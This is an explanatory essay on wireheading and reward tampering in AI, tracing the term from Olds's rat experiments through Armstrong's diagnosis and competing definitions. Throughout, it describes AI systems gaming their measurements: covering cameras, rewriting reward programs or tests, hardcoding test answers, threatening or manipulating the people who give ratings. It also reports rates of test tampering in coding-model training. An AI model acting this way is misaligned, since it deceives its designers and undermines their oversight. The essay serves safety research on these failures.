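# Wireheading: how an AI could seize its reward channel, and why uncertain values lead designers to indirect rewards

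## Reward signals and the claim to be examined

Wireheading is a failure in which an AI system takes control of the signal that rewards it instead of doing the work its designers wanted to reward. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, in which designers score a machine's behaviour and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores better. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong traced wireheading to designers not knowing their own values and being bad at predicting how a machine will behave. Judging that claim requires knowing what a reward is, where it comes from and what a machine could do to it.

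### How reinforcement learning uses a reward

A reinforcement learning system consists of an agent, the program that chooses actions, and a process that produces the reward signal, a number that reaches the agent and represents how well it did. The standard mathematical model is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and each state comes with a reward Rₜ. A standard agent looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected value of R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ, where m is the number of steps.

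An agent can get better at earning reward through training, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. It can also plan, using a model of the world to predict the reward from each course of action and choosing the one with the highest prediction. Many systems do both. A system that learns only by trial has to stumble on a way to wirehead before it can repeat it, while a planner with a good enough model could work one out without having tried it.

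Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep her living room clean. She mounts a camera on the wall, writes a program that scores each picture from 0 (chaos) to 10 (spotless), and has the program send the score to the robot once a minute. The score is the reward signal, and the camera, the program and the wireless link make up the reward channel.

The designer cares about the room, though, and only cares about the score because it usually goes up when the room gets cleaner. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, keep these two things apart by distinguishing intended from observed rewards. The intended reward is the one the designer would give if she saw the true state of the room and judged it by what she really values. The observed reward is the number that actually arrives at the robot. Here is how the two might compare,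 with invented numbers, for a room that starts at 1:

| What the robot does | Observed reward afterwards | Intended reward afterwards | Reward channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puts toys and books back on the shelves | 9 | 9 | Untouched |
| Pushes everything under the sofa | 9 | 3 | Untouched |
| Sticks a photograph of a tidy room over the lens | 10 | 1 | Taken over |
| Rewrites the scoring program so that it always outputs 10 | 10 | 1 | Taken over |

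Pushing the toys under the sofa is reward gaming, because it exploits a flaw in the scoring while the reward channel still works as designed. Rewriting the program takes over the channel itself, which is wireheading. Reward hacking is the umbrella term for both. Researchers disagree about where reward gaming ends and wireheading begins, and the photograph over the lens is one of the cases that are hard to classify.

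The robot's objective counts only the observed score, and over an hour the photograph earns more of it than cleaning does. Suppose honest cleaning takes twenty minutes, during which the score averages 5, and the room then stays at 9 for the other forty. The observed and intended totals are both 100 + 360 = 460. Sticking up the photograph takes one minute at a score of 1 and then yields 59 minutes at 10, for an observed total of 591. The intended total is 60, since the room stays as filthy as it was at the start.

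This can happen even when the learning algorithm has no fault, as long as the robot's actions can affect the channel, and in a real room they can. For an agent that acts in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest treating the state as the state of the entire universe, so the camera is part of the state just as the toys are. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about hardware. Even an abstract reward, such as a board game's score, has to be produced by a physical device, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle tamper with it.

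They also described a slightly different version of the cleaning robot, which works in an office and is rewarded when its environment is free of messes. The robot might switch off its vision so that it finds no messes, cover them with something opaque, or hide from people who could point out new ones. If the designers instead rewarded it for each mess it cleaned up, it might make more messes. They added that an agent with an easy route to high reward would not be inclined to stop using it.

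### Where the word comes from

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was studying a region of the midbrain in rats when an electrode missed its target in one animal. Thompson (1999) reprints Olds's own account in *James Olds*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. Olds gave the rat a mild electric shock to the brain whenever it walked into one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back to that corner. By the second day he could steer it to almost any spot by shocking it for each step in the right direction. After withholding food from the rat for 24 hours, he put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and a brain shock halfway down the right one. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never went on to the food.

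Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then let rats deliver the shocks themselves. They published the results as Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing a lever in the box sent current into the rat's brain during three hours of testing, and the current was off for another thirty minutes. If a rat pressed more when the current was on than when it was off, stimulation at that site worked as a reward, and if it pressed less, as a punishment. The first animal in the lever box pressed about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the current after half an hour, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

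Later work showed how strong the effect could be. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to get more brain stimulation, and they tolerated far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal. The effect depended on the electrode's location. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain, kept pressing until they were physically exhausted. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to become sated. One that pressed 1,000 times in each daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

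AISafety.info's *What is “wireheading”?* repeats the popular story that some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. The 1954 sessions were far too short for that, but the story has a basis in other work. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that rats in later experiments preferred stimulation to food "to the point of starvation", and *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of research on this kind of stimulation, also reports that rats pursue it over food and water.

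A rat's reward system normally responds to food, water and mates, so behaviour that earns the reward also tends to keep the animal alive. The electrode raises the signal without the food, just as the photograph raises the robot's score without the cleaning. The comparison with AI is good in this respect. It is weaker in another, because people implanted the electrodes and gave the rats a pedal they could hardly avoid stepping on. Olds found that a rat would press the pedal about 25 times in its first hour even with no current, because the pedal stood in front of the only opening in the box. The experiments therefore show what a learner does once a shortcut is within reach. They are not evidence that a learner would look for a shortcut or build one, which is the more worrying possibility with a capable AI.

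The word "wirehead" came from science fiction, but its exact origin is unclear. People usually credit Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy", which *Galaxy* magazine first published in January 1969 as "The Organleggers". As SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts the plot, a detective in 2123 finds an old friend dead in an armchair, grinning. The man has starved to death with a "droud" in his skull, a cylinder that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centres. But in a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who had browsed the story reported finding only "current addiction" there, and "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", another Niven story about the same detective. Another contributor remembered wireheads in an earlier book by William Burroughs but did not look up the page.

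By the time Armstrong wrote, AI researchers were using "wireheading" as a technical term. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to agents with an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward". Amodei and colleagues used it for cases where an agent tampers with the physical implementation of its reward, and treated reward hacking as the more general problem. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, cites work on the problem going back to 2008 and describes wireheading as rational, almost by definition, for an agent that seeks to maximise reward. The meaning has held fairly steady since. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulation of the apparatus that measures reward, and applies the term to language models.

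### Armstrong's classification

Most surveys of AI safety sort the field by technical problem or by method of control. Armstrong (2017), in *AI safety*, a short post of 19 May 2017 on the forum LessWrong, proposed sorting it by the human weakness behind each problem. He listed three human problems:

- People do not know their own values, although they know them better looking back than looking ahead.
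- People are not agents and lack stable values, and humanity as a whole is even less of an agent.
- People predict the behaviour of an AI poorly.

To these he added one central problem on the machine's side, which is that AIs could become extremely powerful.

"Agent" has a stricter meaning here than in reinforcement learning, where any program that chooses actions counts. Another posted version of *AI safety* makes this clearer with the wording "not (idealised) agents". An idealised agent has a fixed set of goals and acts on them consistently. Threats, tricks, seduction, exhaustion and drugs can lead real people to act against their own interests. Armstrong argues that if people were clearly defined agents, it would be easy to define what counts as a trick and rule it out. Because they are not, it takes an argument to settle whether a heroin injection is a legitimate way of changing what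 someone wants.

The difficulty comes from the combination of human failings and powerful AI. Armstrong wrote that there would be no problem if people were agents, knew their values and could predict whether a given AI would follow those values. The human failings would also matter much less if AIs were weak.

Armstrong then went through the field's topics one by one, with two entries for wireheading. One covers an AI that takes control of the reward channel. He attributed this problem to the fact that humans "don't know their values (and hence use an indirect reward)" and to their "poor predictions about the AI's actions". An indirect reward is a signal that stands in for what the designers value, as the camera's score stands in for a clean room. The other entry covers an AI that takes control of the human. He gave the same two causes for this problem and added that humans are not agents.

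The addition makes sense if the owner of the room replaces the camera and rates the robot's work each evening. The robot could then raise its reward by influencing the owner. Amodei and colleagues worried about this case in particular, because an agent might have an incentive to coerce or harm the person who gives the reward. Putting a photograph over a lens is clearly interference, but it is much harder to say where persuading a person becomes interference. A rule against "taking control of the owner" would have to define that boundary.

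Armstrong gave his diagnosis as one line in a list, without arguing for it at length, and its wording is ambiguous. He wrote that incomplete specifications, where designers leave something out of the reward, are caused by either ignorance of values or bad prediction. For wireheading, he joined the two with "and". This could mean that wireheading requires both failings, so that fixing one would prevent it, or only that both contribute.

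The claim depends heavily on the word "hence", which makes unknown values the reason for using an indirect reward. But the owner of the cleaning robot may know exactly what she means by a clean room and still need a camera to check whether the room is clean. The first question is therefore how far ignorance of values explains the use of indirect rewards. The diagnosis also depends on the assumption that an agent with an indirect reward would seize the channel if it could. The robot's hour of arithmetic supports this for a machine that chooses its actions for the sake of observed reward, but whether training produces such machines is a separate question. As for bad predictions, a designer who foresaw the photograph could put the camera out of reach. She would then have to foresee the next trick too, and it is not obvious that foresight alone would ever give her a reward worth maximising.

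## What counts as wireheading

The photograph over the lens is hard to classify because the robot breaks nothing. The camera still sends an accurate picture of what is in front of it, and the program still scores that picture correctly. Everitt and colleagues handle such cases by naming the parts of the reward channel that an agent must leave alone. In a post written after his diagnosis, Armstrong looked instead at what the agent does to a measurement, whichever part of the world provides it. The two approaches give the same answer in most cases, and where they differ, the answer usually depends on what the designers intended.

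### Naming the parts an agent must not touch

At the centre of most reward channels is what Everitt and colleagues call the implemented reward function, usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number. Something has to supply that information, and people often train or update the program as well. An agent can interfere at each of these points:

- **Reward function tampering:** the agent edits the program or overwrites its output.
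- **Feedback tampering:** the agent influences the feedback or updates that shape the program. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a form of reward function tampering.
- **Input tampering:** the agent leaves the program alone and falsifies what it reads.

In one example of feedback tampering, an agent gets wireless updates from its manufacturer. It works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

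Designers often want to change a reward function, so not every influence on it can count as tampering. Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which a designer expects the implemented function to match the intended one, now or eventually. The designer may never have written these conditions down. An agent tampers with the function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

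They illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At time t its observed reward is

Rₜ = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b can each be +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are a = +1 and b = −1, but the agent starts out with a reward for rocks. A user on the grid corrects the values if the agent visits. Two other tiles flip a and b when the agent steps on them. The designer's conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on those tiles.

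The plan with the highest observed reward is to set both a and b to +1 and push everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks, that gives an observed reward of 3 per step and an intended reward of 1 − 2 = −1. Avoiding the user would also be tampering, even though it leaves a and b unchanged, because the designer was relying on the user's correction.

The definition of input tampering is similar. A reward function relies on a relationship between its input and the task-relevant features of the world. This relationship can vary harmlessly, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows another part of the room. An agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relationship outside the range that the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a picture in front of a camera to explain why they refer to task-relevant features and not to the whole state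 of the world. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture breaks the link between the camera's output and the tidiness of the room.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, divided the channel more finely. Theoretical models of AI often describe a "dualistic" agent, which stands outside its world and affects it only through a fixed output. A partially embedded agent has some of its own parts inside the world, where its actions can reach them. They identified six such parts, which come in pairs of a signal and the process that produces it:

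| Part | What a cleaning robot could do to it |
| --- | --- |
| Reward signal | Overwrite each incoming score with the maximum |
| Reward mapping | Replace the scoring rule with one that gives every room the maximum |
| Observation signal | Replace the incoming picture with the one that scores highest |
| Observation mapping | Change the process that turns the room into a picture |
| Belief | Overwrite its stored belief about how tidy the room is |
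| Belief update | Rewrite the routine that forms beliefs, so that any evidence points to a tidy room |

The last two rows are the main addition. Some researchers have proposed basing rewards on an agent's beliefs about the world, so that a robot gains nothing by closing its eyes. Majha and colleagues pointed out that beliefs are also stored in memory, so an agent that can edit its memory could edit its beliefs. They also showed that the parts at risk depend on what the reward is computed from. For example, a robot has a reason to fake its observations only if its reward depends on them.

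Majha and colleagues' formal definition doesn't mention intentions. It compares an embedded agent, which can affect its own parts, with a dualistic agent, which can affect only the outside world. If the two have different sets of policies in every environment except some simple ones, the embedded agent is "wirehead-vulnerable". If the sets have no policy in common, it is "strongly" wirehead-vulnerable. The definition includes a robot that wipes dust off its own lens as well as one that covers the lens, because both act on their observation mapping, which a dualistic agent could never do. Majha and colleagues acknowledged that they might be including some desirable cases, such as an agent that improves the way it collects data.

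Leo Gao's post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" more narrowly, only for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. It gives separate names to tampering with the reward function and tampering with that function's inputs. By contrast, Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, linked input tampering to wireheading. His example was the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent control everything it observes. He considered it a precise analogue of the rat's lever because in both cases the learner's own action raises its reward, but he added that no such exact analogue exists for agents without a reward signal.

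### Armstrong's narrow channel

A definition that lists protected parts can miss any part its writer didn't think of. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong (2019) accepted such definitions as correct within their scope, but wanted one that covers channels nobody had specified in advance. He also rejected an earlier proposal that counted any divergence between an agent's true goal and its substitute for that goal as wireheading. That would make wireheading almost as broad as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

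His own definition starts with a goal G, which may be implicit, and a "narrow measurement channel" that people intend as a measure of G. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates the channel so that the channel no longer measures G. Anything that plays this role can be the channel, including a wire, a person or a patch of air.

The word "narrow" matters most in Armstrong's main example, an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. Suppose people want higher pressure because they expect it to bring better weather. Barometer readings stand in for atmospheric pressure, which stands in for good weather. If the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really rises, but people are much worse off. This could also be called taking over a measurement, if atmospheric pressure is treated as a "measurement" of good weather. Armstrong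 ruled that out by requiring the measuring system to be, in some sense, much smaller than what it measures. That excludes the carbon dioxide case, where the AI changes the world on the same scale as the goal itself.

The atmosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg, so raising the pressure at the surface by 1% takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ kg of extra gas. If the world has 10,000 barometers and the AI seals each of them in a dome with a cubic metre of air, raising the pressure inside all the domes by 1% takes about 120 kg. The barometers show the same increase either way. A narrow channel matters in practice because it lets an agent get the same observed reward with far less effort.

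"Much smaller" is probably best read as describing how little of the goal an agent has to deal with to control the measurement, because physical size alone cannot explain the difference. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that manages an economy and gets its reward from indicators such as unemployment and GDP. It could influence survey techniques and accounting rules so that the figures improve while the economy does not. A national statistics office is a big organisation, but it is narrow compared with the economy. Similarly, a file of twenty tests can be longer than the piece of software it tests, but it checks only twenty inputs, and the software may have to handle millions.

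Armstrong's treatment of two video games fits this reading. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling to hit the same targets and raise its score, and never finished the race. He thought this was probably not wireheading, because the game's world is so simple that going round and hitting targets is most of what the agent is supposed to do. He would be more willing to call a similar loop wireheading in SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect taxes, population, amenities and much else. Everitt and colleagues would call both cases gaming, since neither agent tampers with the scoring or its inputs.

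### The definitions applied to hard cases

Armstrong gave verdicts on the weather AI, and Everitt and colleagues on a car with a faulty GPS receiver. The other entries below come from applying each definition to the case.

| Case | Everitt and colleagues | Armstrong | Majha and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather AI rewrites its reward counter | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading (reward signal) |
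| It threatens the people who set its reward | Reward function or feedback tampering | Wireheading | Outside their model |
| It seizes the barometers and sets them high | Input tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading (observations) |
| It builds small pressurised domes over them | Input tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading (observations) |
| It fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Gaming | Not wireheading | Not wireheading |
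| Car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver | Input tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading (observations) |
| Program edits its tests | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading (reward mapping) |
| Program memorises the answers to its tests | Gaming | Borderline | Not wireheading |

Rewriting the counter is easy to classify. The counter holds the output of the reward function, is tiny compared with the atmosphere, and measures nothing after the AI rewrites it. Seizing the barometers is nearly as easy to classify, because the reward function still works but receives false numbers. Threats are harder. If people set each reward by hand, their judgement is the reward function. If their ratings train a program, the threat corrupts the feedback. Majha and colleagues assumed a setup with no human in the loop, so their categories don't cover threats.

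Putting domes over the barometers is like putting the photograph over the lens. Each barometer correctly reports the pressure of the air around it, but that pressure no longer indicates the pressure of the atmosphere outside. Everitt and colleagues' definition counts this as input tampering, because the relationship between the readings and the task has left its intended range. Majha and colleagues reach the same conclusion by defining "observation" as the part of the world that directly affects the sensors, although they admit that it is hard to decide where the state ends and the observation begins.

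Armstrong used the domes to show that his own definition has no sharp boundary. One dome around the whole planet would not be wireheading, since the AI would really have raised the pressure of the atmosphere. If the small domes grow and merge, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear case of something else. A commenter replied that the goals behind these actions do not change so smoothly. The commenter argued that no reasonably simple goal lies between one that favours small domes and one that favours a single large dome, so an AI would have no reason to build medium-sized ones. That may make ambiguous cases rarer in practice, but a definition still has to cover the ones that occur.

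In the GPS case, a self-driving car discovers a bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. The position reading is a narrow channel for measuring whether the car has arrived, and the car has made it useless for that purpose. This is wireheading under Armstrong's definition, and Everitt and colleagues classify it as input tampering. The case would be closer to gaming if the receiver had always given a wrong position in one particular street, because tall buildings reflect the satellite signals, and the car learned to park there. The car would then have gone to a place where the reading was already wrong, without changing how the reading depends on its position. Still, in both cases the passenger is stranded and the flaw existed before the car found it.

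Programs that edit their tests are the most practical of these cases, because developers often reward coding models for passing automatic tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain measurement tampering, in which an AI subverts several measurements to make the outcome look good. If the tests determine the reward, they are part of the reward function, and editing them so that bad code passes is reward function tampering. It is also wireheading in Armstrong's sense, because the tests no longer measure whether the code works.

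One of the datasets that Roger and colleagues built contains a subtler version. Short programs describe a vault with a diamond in it, and three checks look for the diamond by its shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one program, a robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness stays behind and passes the unaltered hardness check. Other lines of code force the remaining two checks to pass. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the rock is false input and the forced answers are changes to the measuring process. Under Armstrong's, the two need not be separated.

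Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, and it leaves the tests alone but stores the right answer for each of their twenty lists. The tests work exactly as the designers built them, so for Everitt and colleagues this is gaming. The case is less clear under Armstrong's definition. He did not count "teaching to the test" in schools as wireheading, because teachers would drill students and have them memorise facts anyway, but he made an exception for extreme cases. A program that contains only twenty stored answers and cannot sort any other list seems fairly extreme, so it may count as wireheading.

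Recent work on coding models distinguishes the two behaviours. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, lists tampering with the way tests run and narrow fixes for special cases as separate kinds of reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed training runs of the language model Qwen-Turbo and found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of runs, tampering with the surrounding evaluation software in 8.25%, and overfitting to visible tests in 30%. Runs with the two kinds of tampering passed 47% and 41% of the time, compared with an average of 60% for all runs. A program can therefore tamper with its reward channel and gain nothing, which is a reason to define tampering by its effect on the channel rather than by the reward that follows.

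### The boundary with reward gaming

Kumar and colleagues separated gaming from tampering by means of two assumptions that researchers usually make about rewards. Feedback is accurate if the reward that the designer supplies reflects what she really wants. It is secure if the reward that reaches the agent is the one she supplied. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, and tampering exploits insecure feedback. If I is the intended reward, S the supplied reward and O the observed reward, the total error splits in two:

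O − I = (S − I) + (O − S).

The term S − I is the error due to gaming, and O − S is the error due to tampering. When the cleaning robot pushed the toys under the sofa, the intended reward was 3, but the scoring program correctly returned 9 for the picture it received, so all six points of error come from S − I. When the robot rewrote the program, it received a 10 for a filthy room that the original version would have given a 1, so all nine points of error come from O − S.

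Whether the photograph over the lens counts as tampering or gaming depends on what the designer supplies. If she supplies a camera and a program that together score the room, then S is the score of 1 they would have given the uncovered view, and the error is tampering. If she supplies only the program, then S is the score of 10 it correctly gives to a picture of a tidy room, and the error is gaming. Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward tampering from gaming in general, but they also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which false input fools the reward function.

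*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* offers a more formal test. An action is "task-focused" if it affects the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world, and an agent wireheads when it exploits an action that affects its observations in some other way. The test works well for the paper's own case, a language model that receives the grade it gives itself, because writing a high grade changes the observed reward without changing the quality of the answer. It works less well for the photograph, because if the state includes the photograph's position, the robot has affected its observations through the state. If the state is the entire universe, the same is true of the edited scoring program, and nothing would count as wireheading. Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide first which part of the world is the task.

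Researchers make that decision differently. The same paper mentions a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The paper classifies this as reward hacking, not wireheading. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, puts "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as rewritten tests and reward tampering. The gripper did nothing to the camera, and moving around was its job. Whether it tampered depends on whether the designers meant to allow positions that blocked the view.

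A reader of Armstrong's post asked why anyone should care about the distinction, since the remedy for every kind of reward hacking is a reward that matches the real goal. The distinction matters because this remedy deals only with S − I. A perfect scoring rule doesn't help if the robot can replace it, and putting the camera out of reach does nothing about the toys under the sofa. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* likewise argues that designers should address gaming by specifying the reward better and wireheading by preventing the agent from controlling its reward signal.

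### Channels that run through people

When a person supplies the reward, the person is part of the channel. Armstrong had no doubt that the weather AI that threatens people is wireheading. That case is easy because nobody would accept a frightened person's rating as evidence about air pressure. Kumar and colleagues discussed a harder case, in which a personal assistant program learns from its user's ratings and encourages the user to play addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and the user sincerely gives higher ratings. The assistant could also persuade the user that the services that are easiest for it to automate are the most important, or that sources critical of it are untrustworthy.

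They treated this as tampering, and measured it against the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". The standard is reasonable, but a designer who applies it still has to distinguish persuasion from interference. A good assistant also changes what its user wants, for instance by recommending a composer the user has never heard of. The designer could not tell from the ratings how the new taste for the composer differs from the new taste for the games. Both definitions of wireheading have this problem, because a designer has to know what a person's rating should measure before she can say that it has stopped measuring it.

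An AI can stimulate human pleasure without wireheading itself, although GreaterWrong's *Wireheading* also uses the word for the artificial stimulation of a human brain. Suppose designers reward an AI for the amount of pleasure in the world, and it puts electrodes in everyone's head. This makes the people wireheads but not the AI, because its reward channel still measures the amount of pleasure correctly and it has changed the world on the same scale as its goal, as it did with the carbon dioxide. The designers' mistake was to leave out everything else that people value. Suppose instead that the reward comes from ten people who report how happy the world is, and the AI puts electrodes in only those ten heads. This is wireheading in both senses, because the AI has also taken over a narrow channel that was supposed to measure everyone's happiness.

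### Whether the label depends on intentions

One objection is that wireheading is only a matter of how people describe a system, because nothing in a Markov decision process marks one part of the world as "the reward function". Everitt and colleagues accept this about their own definition. In the grid with the rocks and diamonds, one can treat the values a and b as ordinary features of the state, and then stepping on the tiles and collecting everything is the best policy. The same grid, with the same numbers, could also describe a sorting machine whose settings are a and b, and whose owner wants the agent to set it to accept both materials. Changing a and b would then be the agent's task rather than tampering.

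Armstrong agreed that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If an AI competes with another for the highest score in a game, and its owners do not care how it gets the score, taking control of the score is what they wanted it to do.

The reply to this objection is that wireheading is supposed to be defined by the designer's intentions. It is a way of failing at a task, so it cannot be identified from a description of the world that leaves out the task. Similarly, whether someone had the right to sign a cheque cannot be determined from the chemistry of the ink, but nobody concludes that forgery is unreal. Once a designer has said what her robot must leave alone, whether it did so is a question of fact. The objection does show that wireheading cannot be identified from the mathematics alone, and the robot that wipes its lens illustrates the problem with purely mathematical definitions.

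A definition of wireheading should consider what the designers intended, but it need not consider what the machine intended. Kumar and colleagues said they had no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that fails to keep it working, so they measured how far the feedback had changed. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, took a similar approach to AI systems that rewrite their own harness, the software that runs them and scores their results. They classify a change by the job of the code it affects, such as evaluating or recording results, and by the obligation it violates. For example, an edit that replaces a measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it violates the obligation that a record must match what it represents. An auditor can apply these categories by comparing the software before and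 after the change, without considering what the model meant to do. The location of an edit is not enough to show whether it is harmful, and their dataset pairs harmful edits with harmless ones in the same place with the same apparent purpose.

How much a designer has to know about her own intentions depends on the reward channel. To protect a test file, she can often forbid any change to it, without a theory of good software. To protect a camera, she has to say which views of the room are acceptable. To protect a person whose tastes the agent can change, she has to say which changes would be corruption and which would be ordinary learning, which requires much of the knowledge about values that Armstrong thinks people lack.

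## Why designers who do not know their values use indirect rewards

If the owner of the cleaning robot could write down exactly what makes a living room good to live in, she could try to reward the robot for that. Armstrong's "hence" assumes that she cannot, and that this is why she ends up with a score or a rating. He did not spell out the steps in between, but the argument probably runs like this:

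1. To reward an AI directly for what they value, designers need an explicit statement of what that is.
2. For most tasks that matter, people cannot give one.
3. People are better at judging an outcome they can see than at describing good outcomes in advance.
4. Designers therefore reward the AI through something that reacts to outcomes, such as a button, a rating or a test.

A reward of this kind is only evidence of value. A high rating usually follows good work, but bad work can get one too.

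The need for an explicit statement is hard to dispute, because a program cannot calculate a reward from a formula nobody has written. An AI could try to infer people's values from their behaviour, but it would then be relying on that behaviour as evidence. The claim about judging outcomes goes back to Armstrong's remark that people know their values better in retrospect. Armstrong also saw this as the idea behind research on corrigibility, which tries to build AIs that people can interrupt and correct. People who could not have said in advance what they wanted may still notice that things are going wrong.

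*Value is Complex and Fragile*, an essay on AI risk, illustrates both claims about people. A man asks his assistant to find a bike he can buy that day, and she sends him a list of bikes for sale all over the world. When he asks for a local one, he gets expensive bikes, then children's bikes, then bikes in need of repair. The essay then imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes whatever its user asks for more probable. The user, who is in a wheelchair, asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and a gas explosion throws her body out. Many attempts later, he asks for her to be sitting next to him, unharmed, within ten minutes. One fireman brings her out safely, but the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries. The user knows at once that he does not want this, although he had never had the thought "rescue my mother without killing a dozen firemen".

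This is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how often instructions fail in this way. It also does not rule out a full statement of someone's values. The essay concedes that a brain is finite, so some finite description of it would predict every judgement its owner would make. But nobody has such a description, and the argument depends only on that.

*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), uses chess as a contrasting example, a task whose reward people can write down: 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other. They can do this because the rules of chess already define winning. A player cares about her queen only because it helps her win, so the queen needs no reward of its own. But knowing the goal does not by itself protect the device that produces the score.

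Designers may also use indirect rewards for reasons other than ignorance of their values. Van Roy points out that a complex task can have infinitely many states, and that conveying a reward for each would take people too much time and thought. A designer could know her values but lack the time to specify every reward or, like the owner with her camera, be unable to check every outcome herself. Armstrong's diagnosis explains an indirect reward only if the designer would still need it with unlimited time and a perfect view of the outcome.

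### How well people can state what they value

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known evidence that people lack insight into their own choices. In a supposed consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

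In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered quick questions such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they gave reasons for their answers such as their mother using Tide. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with everyday theories about what would plausibly cause them. These explanations are correct when the theory happens to fit.

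Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper in the stocking experiment may have been unaware that position influenced her and still have known that she was trying to compare quality. To write a reward, a designer needs to know what she is trying to find, but not every cause of her choices. Hidden causes will still distort any ratings she gives.

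More recent experiments suggest that people know a good deal about what they are trying to find. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Afterwards, the participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made their reports easy to get right, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy were worse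 than the participant at reporting the weights. A group of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

These results count against the general claim that people do not know their own values. But the participants had a big advantage over a designer, because the researchers gave them the list of attributes. The user of the Outcome Pump could have said how much he cared about firemen if asked, but firemen were not on his list. A designer also has to say how the attributes combine into a single reward, and people were worse at this. Only 35% to 47% of the participants correctly reported the method they had used to turn their weights into a choice.

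Describing a good outcome in advance often means predicting how it will feel, and people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long future events will affect their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, call this the "impact bias". Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to improve their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 but reported an improvement of 15 a year later. It also describes a study in which people on dialysis rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Healthy people rated theirs at 0.8 but guessed it would be −0.4 if they were on dialysis.

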